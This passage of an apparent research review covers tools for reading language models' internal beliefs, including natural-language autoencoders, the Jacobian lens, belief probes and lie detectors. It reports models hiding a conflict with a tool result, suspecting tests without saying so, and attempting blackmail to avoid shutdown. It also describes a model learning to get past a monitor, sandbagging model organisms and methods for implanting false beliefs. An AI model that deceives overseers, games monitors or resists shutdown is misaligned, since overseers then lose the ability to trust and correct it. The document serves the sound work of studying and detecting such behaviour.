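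The wording of the question matters too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about ten points in either direction. On one query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an unrelated story about users choosing a brand name because it was easy to remember. The oracles' narrow training set probably made the problem worse. But any question gives an oracle something to guess from. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can plausibly answer "yes" without having learned anything from the activation.

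### How a natural-language autoencoder learns

An NLA removes that cue, because nobody asks it anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. An activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into text, and an activation reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The target model reads ordinary text. The researchers take an activation $h$ from a middle-to-late layer and scale it to length 1.
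2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ (multiplied by a constant) replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer $h$ came from, reads only $z$. A learned linear map converts its last activation into an estimate of $h$.
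4. The squared distance between $h$ and the estimate is the error. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer, making descriptions that led to a small error more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and reward each according to its error. Both models therefore minimise

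$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}_\phi(\cdot \mid h)} \Big[ \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}_\theta(z) \rVert_2^2 \Big]$$

where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer's reward for a description is $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}_\theta(z) \rVert_2^2$, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This formula does not require the text to be English, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the snippet ends, and both halves of the NLA train on these summaries. This keeps the output readable, but the verbalizer learns what an explanation sounds like from another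 model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases.

They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The supervised stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Using the finished tool is expensive as well. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

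### Informative text that need not be true

The objective rewards any text that helps the reconstructor find the right activation. Suppose the target model is processing a text about Korean historical records. The description "This is a piece of writing" is true but gets almost no reward, because it fits nearly every activation. "Historical records of the Joseon dynasty" gets a large reward because it narrows the possibilities. In one such case, the NLA's description also included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's royal annals. That detail may still have helped the reconstructor, since the name evokes the right country, period and genre. The loss only compares activations and doesn't check the description against the text, so it also doesn't penalize the verbalizer for false claims that the reconstructor has learned to ignore.

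Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat over training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations, though even the false claims were usually related to the text. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

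Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes. This is sensible, but a claim repeated at ten neighbouring tokens is weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because the tokens' activations overlap and the same verbalizer, with the same biases, describes all of them.

These checks cover only claims about the input text. An overseer cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", but there is nothing to check those against, and their error rate could be higher or lower than for claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, an outside study, does not call even an implausible description "false", because nobody can rule out that the computation contains something like what it describes.

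The verbalizer's explanations might also have contained a code that human readers would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstructions from the altered text were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Scores rose during training for all three target models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy had already come from the supervised stage. They point out that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests. The tests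 therefore show that training improves an NLA, but they can't show that using one is better than reading the transcript.

### Case studies from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the first plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations named the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. These findings led the team to the faulty training data that caused the switches, though Claude Opus could later guess the cause without the tool. Because all five transcripts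 contained a switch, this test doesn't measure how often an NLA names a language when no switch follows.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA explanations, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported the finding that the model relied on its own answer, because a feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool ran, outweighed the one for the tool's result. It gave much less evidence about whether the model meant to deceive, which an overseer would most want to know.

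Researchers can also test an NLA's explanation by turning an edited version of it into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA's explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is better evidence than a similar experiment that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time, because the "penalty" edit did not name the desired output. However, small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour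 in the number experiment, and the result does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

The most important use of NLAs in the audit was to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention suspecting a test in its written reasoning. But an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

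Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed when the belief should have changed. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness of testing if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

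- On real use of Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5%. In 7 of these 10, the model never voiced any suspicion.
- Adding a steering vector for being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on each, although several differences were within the noise.

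The results agree with one another, which is reasonable evidence that NLAs detect something related to tests, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate in real use could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation is not clearly higher. The grader also counted a phrase like "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science benchmark) as awareness, but a model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. A steering vector built from a prompt about testing might also add mentions of tests to the explanations without changing what the model believes.

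The most worrying result came from the blackmail test, the only evaluation on which the model often wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA found less awareness there than the written text contained. One reason is that the explanations covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. An NLA's failure to find suspicion is therefore poor evidence that the model has none, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

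They also acknowledge that asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work. They prefer NLAs because a deceptive model might lie, and because a model that rereads the whole transcript might notice clues it had missed earlier. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and they can only speculate about whether it avoids adding inferences of its own. In later tests by other researchers, NLAs did poorly at predicting how an edit to the prompt would change behaviour. In Anthropic's own experiment, an automated auditor was better at finding a hidden objective when it had an NLA.

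### The Jacobian lens and the "workspace"

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can't write sentences, but it also has no second language model that could invent them. Its matrix for layer $\ell$ and its readout are:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right] \quad (s \ge t), \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

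Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average runs over prompts and over pairs of tokens $t$ and $s$, where $s$ is $t$ or a later token. On a single prompt, the derivative would mostly reflect how that prompt uses the activation. Averaging leaves the general tendency, so the top-ranked tokens are words the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, if the occasion arises.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that these words also reveal what the model is silently reasoning with. It claims that a small set of directions in the activations, the "J-space", carries what the model can report and reason with, while most processing happens elsewhere. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The paper's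 claim is about function, and it takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The main evidence comes from swaps. Each token has its own direction, and the researchers exchange the strengths of two of them while leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+} h$$

Here $V$ holds the two directions, $c$ the activation's coordinates along them, and $\sigma$ exchanges the coordinates. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model answer 6 instead of 8. Over 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

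Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation. They computed a direction for each hidden step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the other part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses for this kind of reasoning. It also raises a problem for NLAs, because the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance. An NLA could in principle reconstruct 80% of the variance and leave out the part that matters most for the decision.

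The lens misses some of what a model does. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the output, and a routine computation can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a bad behaviour that training had turned into a habit might also bypass it.

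In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage", "threat", "survival", "fake" and "fictional" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written a word. The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words related to testing. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, which is not very surprising, because these directions are defined as the ones that lead the model to say such words. More interestingly, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the others it refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

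The lens produces only a list of words, which an auditor has to interpret from context. "Fake" appeared here as a sign that the model doubted the scenario. In another transcript, it appeared while the model read fabricated search results, and in a third while the model was inventing a software bug to present as a real one. The word alone does not identify what is fake or who is faking it. A similar ambiguity arose in a test on a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On harmless requests for code, the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly", but much of this signal was already there after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised any. The words might reflect an intention, or just what the model had recently read.

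Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper. One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Another is by Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Readings in system cards

A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, circuit tracing and SAE features among the methods in its alignment assessment, and describes their use as an experiment. Anthropic goes further in the card for Claude Mythos 5, a model that sometimes takes reckless actions to complete a user's task. It writes that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware these actions are transgressive. It also reports significant rates of awareness of being tested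 or graded, which the model does not always state.

The wording is cautious, but a claim about awareness still goes well beyond the evidence for any single reading. Anthropic's publicity is bolder than its technical work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for a general audience, the company promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", whereas in the technical paper it advises scepticism about individual factual claims in the explanations.

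*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates how aware the model is of being tested and states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to NLAs. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, one Claude model wrote the summaries used in the NLA's initial training, another supplied the activations, and a third judged whether the NLA's claims were true.

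Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts its analysis of model internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The assessment's summary relies mainly on behavioural audits and on monitoring of the model's use inside the company. It makes sense to use tools with unknown error rates this way, as a check on a conclusion based on other evidence. But the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

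## What counts as a model's belief and how a test can establish it

To check a transparency tool's reading, such as "the model suspects a test", researchers need to know what the model believes. They could test a person's beliefs by offering a bet or watching what the person does. But language models have no use for winnings, and many tests only let them write text, which may be dishonest. Researchers also use different working definitions of belief, so a model can count as believing something under one definition but not another.

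### Three working definitions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. On their account, a model believes a sentence if it internally tags the sentence as true and uses the tag to work out what to write. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on topics where the model should know the answer, the tags are mostly right. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model performs well.
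- Coherence: a strong belief in "Paris is in France" comes with a strong disbelief in the negation, and rephrasing the sentence changes nothing.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the qualities of job applicants.
- Use: the tags guide what the model does.

The accuracy requirement restricts testing to settled facts. A test set can't include open questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, although people often want to ask them.

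Many tests of lie detectors use a simpler standard, treating a model as believing whatever its default persona, the helpful assistant, says consistently when the prompt gives it no reason to say anything else. For example, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it to lie about them. This method is easy and usually reasonable, but it assumes that the model still holds the belief when the prompt changes. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement, whereas some earlier work required only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context.

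The third definition treats belief as a hidden state that someone infers from many answers and actions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behaviour. On this view, an internal tag might be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary. A chess program may play discovered attacks so often that opponents can plan for them, even though nothing in its code represents a discovered attack and each move comes from a fresh search. If language models have some beliefs that are likewise not represented internally, a probe could miss them.

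### Eliciting latent knowledge

Instead of reading a model's beliefs, researchers could train the model to report them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the difficulty with this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. People ask the model questions and reward the answers they judge correct. A direct translator, which reports its own beliefs, can earn full reward, but so can a human simulator, which predicts what the evaluators would conclude and reports that. Both give the same answers wherever the evaluators are right, so training in which the evaluators make no mistakes can't distinguish them.

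*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect. Suppose all those verdicts are right, and the model then receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A direct translator that has spotted the bug answers "incorrect", while a human simulator answers "correct".

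Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal diagrams. They represent the model's beliefs as its own causal model of the world, $\mathcal{M}^A$. If the question is about a variable $Y$ and the model observes $\mathbf{o}$, the answer $y$ is honest when it is the model's best guess:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{o}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{o}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

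An answer is truthful when it is correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and repeats one of their mistakes is honest but not truthful. For an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer, honest and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

The impossibility theorem shows why it may fail anyway. It makes these assumptions:

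- The evaluator rewards whichever answer matches its own best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some in at least one other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training situations.

Such a method may then produce the simulator instead of an honest agent, because both earn the maximum reward throughout training and a method that selects only by reward cannot distinguish them. A companion theorem shows that if evaluators' mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is a simulator. This theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision, provided that the decision affects only the reward and the best policy varies with the circumstances. The framework also assumes that the model and its developers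 divide the world into the same variables, which excludes models whose concepts have no human counterpart.

The main theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which real training doesn't obviously satisfy. Architecture, starting weights and the optimiser all favour some solutions over others, and they might favour translation. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome. It also covers only methods that depend on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability tools as a source of feedback. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a tool, but the tool would have to be validated before anyone could rely on it.

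### Coherence without an answer key

Another way around the evaluators' ignorance is to use facts about belief that hold whatever the answer is. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to 1. In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on this idea, without any labels. The probe reads the activations for a claim $E$ and for its negation $\bar{E}$, assigns them the probabilities $q_E$ and $q_{\bar{E}}$, and learns to minimise

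$$(q_E + q_{\bar{E}} - 1)^2 + \min(q_E, q_{\bar{E}})^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second pushes the probe to take sides, because otherwise it could answer 0.5 to everything.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, extend the first term to any number of related claims. Given the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, they look for the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability and use the distance to it as the measure of incoherence:

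$$L^*(\mathbf{q}) = \min_{\mathbf{p} \,\in\, C} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

Here $C$ contains every coherent set of probabilities for these claims, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two numbers. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to "rainy", 0.3 to "warm and rainy" and 0.3 to "cold and rainy". The last two should add up to 0.5, but they add up to 0.6. With $\ell = (p-q)^2$, the nearest coherent values are about 0.533, 0.267 and 0.267, and the incoherence is about 0.0033. With $\ell = 2(p-q)^2$ and only a claim and its negation, the formula reduces to the first term of the loss above.

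Hess and Levine build on a theorem by Predd and colleagues that gives a reason to care about this distance. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually hold. For any such rule, there is a choice of $\ell$ under which the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent original, whichever claims turn out to be true. Hess and Levine propose measuring the distance for probes at several layers, for rephrasings and for groups of related claims. A distance near zero might justify saying that the model has beliefs about these claims. A large distance could mean that it has none, or that the probes picked out something other than its beliefs.

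In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) object to such probes on empirical and conceptual grounds. Burns and colleagues' method and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences labelled true or false were both unreliable when sentences contained negations. On common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. This failure proved fixable, as *Truth is Universal* later reported 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements with a classifier designed to handle negation.

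The conceptual objection is harder to answer, because truth is only one of many properties that behave coherently. "True and easy to verify online", "believed by most Westerners" and "true in some other possible world" all come close to doing so. In the two-claim version, a probe reaches a loss of zero with any rule that gives 1 to one member of each pair and 0 to the other. More claims and more logical connections would rule out the arbitrary rules, but they can't rule out a complete and consistent alternative to the truth. The second term of the loss also penalises justified uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both "heads" and "tails" for a fair coin is coherent but incurs a loss of 0.25.

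Herrmann and Levinstein therefore make coherence only one of their four requirements. Even all four together may not distinguish belief from other representations. The human simulator has a representation of what its evaluators would call true. That representation is accurate wherever people can check, is about as coherent as the evaluators are, and guides what the model writes.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

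In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a model's answers, rather than its activations, to test whether a single number can account for everything it says and does about an uncertain event. They gave the model 500 cases in each of three domains. It had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. It gave a probability in one, a rougher rating of likelihood in two, and a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, in the other 13.

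The number is $z$, the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The probability it states varies randomly around $z$. Each decision $a_j$ follows

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the prompt and stay the same for all cases. A positive $\beta_j$ means that more belief always makes the action likelier. Given $z$, the 16 answers must be independent of one another, so $z$ has to carry everything they have in common. Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases, inferred $z$ for new cases from part of the answers, and predicted the rest.

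For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even when the domain or the type of instruction had been left out of the fitting, so it is less likely that the formula was just flexible enough to fit anything. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

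Most of this information is available from one question, which asks the model to state a probability. Smolin and Wilder measured how much by dividing the above-chance accuracy they got from the stated probability alone by the above-chance accuracy they got from all the other answers. For example, if the other answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87% correctly, with chance at 50%, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92%. For the best models, the ratio was over 90%. Asking for a probability is therefore a hard baseline to beat for any tool that reads beliefs, at least when the model has no reason to lie.

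They also compared three wordings of the same choice, in which acting is worthwhile if the event's probability is above one third. The first was a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one otherwise. In the second, failing to act when needed was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third was an instruction to act "above 33%". Weaker models often acted only at a higher $z$ when the choice was worded as a bet. Such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

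A model's belief can vary from one conversation to the next. In an experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several openings of a chain of thought for the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each opening. About half the variation in the answers depended on which opening the model had written. A belief that a tool detects in one transcript may therefore not be what the same model believes in another.

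None of these tasks gave the models a motive to deceive. The method infers a model's belief from how it acts in the test, so if a model stated a false probability and consistently acted on it, $z$ would match that false probability instead of the model's actual belief.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Testing a deception detector requires examples that somebody can label with confidence. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples are missing and give three reasons.

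Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead has no theory about what its predator will think, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably similar. A model that summarised loan applications is a harder case. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor or just acquired a habit. To find out, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

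The model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is cast as a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him a false assurance, which the benchmark counts as dishonest, but surrounded it with stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. The false assurance may therefore not be a lie, just as a novelist isn't lying when writing a liar's dialogue. The researchers' question could itself have prompted the model's suspicion, but the stage directions appeared without any such question.

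Finally, a prompt meant to make a model lie can change what it believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to talk the model out of this claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, a detector that classifies "I am Qwen" as honest is correct, even though the test labels the statement a lie.

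Testing only for statements a model knows to be false, without considering intent, still requires establishing what the model knows. It is also too narrow, because it misses statements that are misleading but not false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with such statements, especially after seeing a few examples. Truth probes were significantly worse at catching these than at catching lies.

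Deception labels taken from the chain of thought are sound for current models that write down a plan to deceive. But a test set built from them can't show whether a detector works on deception the model never puts into words. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. In plain conversation, a tester has only two conflicting statements, and nothing shows which one the model believes.

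### Checking the beliefs of model organisms

Training a model to hold a secret doesn't remove the circularity already described, because proving that the model has a hidden belief is itself lie detection. Cooney and colleagues sort the available evidence into three kinds, each with its own weakness. Behaviour in another setting may reveal the belief, but a leading prompt or extra training can create the belief it was supposed to uncover. Evidence from activations relies on the same kind of tools that are being tested. An argument from the training method, such as "we fine-tuned it on this, so it believes it", doesn't rule out that the model learned only a reflex. They also raise the open question of whether making a belief visible to one method makes it easier for other methods to find. If it does, every detector tested this way would get an inflated score.

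Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found none with strong enough evidence of belief to test the strong hope for lie detectors. For *AuditBench* and two families that deliberately underperform, the builders had checked only behaviour. One team that built an underperforming family wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a lie detector doesn't flag such a model, the model may not have been lying.

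The best-supported open-weight family was Gender Secret, whose models act on a fixed assumption about the user's gender and deny having one. Cooney and colleagues built their own versions on two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, and had another model make small corrections. They then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses without the system prompt. When asked directly, the fine-tuned model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, and then denies it.

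The researchers had also trained the models on the reasoning, so it could be just another learned output. They wrote new questions in which the user's gender matters but isn't the topic. One asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases on average, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. Earlier models did worse. One that was meant to assume the user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time, and another that was meant to assume a man did so only 49% of the time.

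Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%, because many of the questions have acceptable answers that don't reveal it. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the male versions because French uses masculine forms by default. A similar check on models that underperform at maths in English gave a clearer result, because they reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. However, the models write these beliefs down in their reasoning, which gives an advantage to any detector that reads it.

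### How deeply implanted facts are held

A claim that researchers implant in a model is the nearest thing to a belief with a known origin. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply models hold such claims by comparing three ways of implanting a falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the weights that store the relevant fact, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treat the falsehood as true. The 24 falsehoods ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A typical one was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

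One study used three criteria for whether a model deeply holds a fact. The fact should affect related tasks, so the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. It should survive challenges, so they told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, the model's activations for the fact should resemble those for facts it learned normally.

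Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Models fine-tuned on documents mostly kept to the false claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The most absurd claims held up less well. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

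A standard truth probe, which Slocum and colleagues had trained on general knowledge and checked on other datasets, usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. It did the same for the prompted models, which abandoned their claims when someone challenged them. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current context rather than what it would maintain under scrutiny, which is a concern for anyone who wants to read beliefs from activations.

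A stricter test gave nearly the opposite result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to find a direction that separates true from false, always testing them on a subject left out of their training. The probes detected most of the false facts, and the ones they missed were among the most plausible: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. But detecting a false fact this way doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

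Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt. On facts the model had not trained on, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The original model's rate was low largely because it named the prompt as its source whenever it went along with a fact, so some of the rise may be a change in what the model writes about its sources. When users pushed back, their model gave up its claims more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

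Sutradhar and Roger checked the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. These words appeared well above the usual level in the original model and hardly at all in the trained one. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact and never citing the prompt, raised the belief rate again on most tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this higher rate is harder to trust because the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief. The lens reading is more independent evidence because the lens was not part of the reward, but a low reading shows only that one sign of disbelief is missing.

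## How well lie detectors and belief probes perform

Most lie detectors separate lies from honest answers well when the lies resemble the detectors' training data, and much less well otherwise. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is due to the detectors and how much is due to problems with the test models and their labels.

### From "quirky" models to Apollo's probe

Early results were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model with a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained linear probes on Alice prompts only, then tested whether the probes' outputs on Bob prompts matched the correct answer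 or the model's wrong one. Probes in the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of a gap it recovered:

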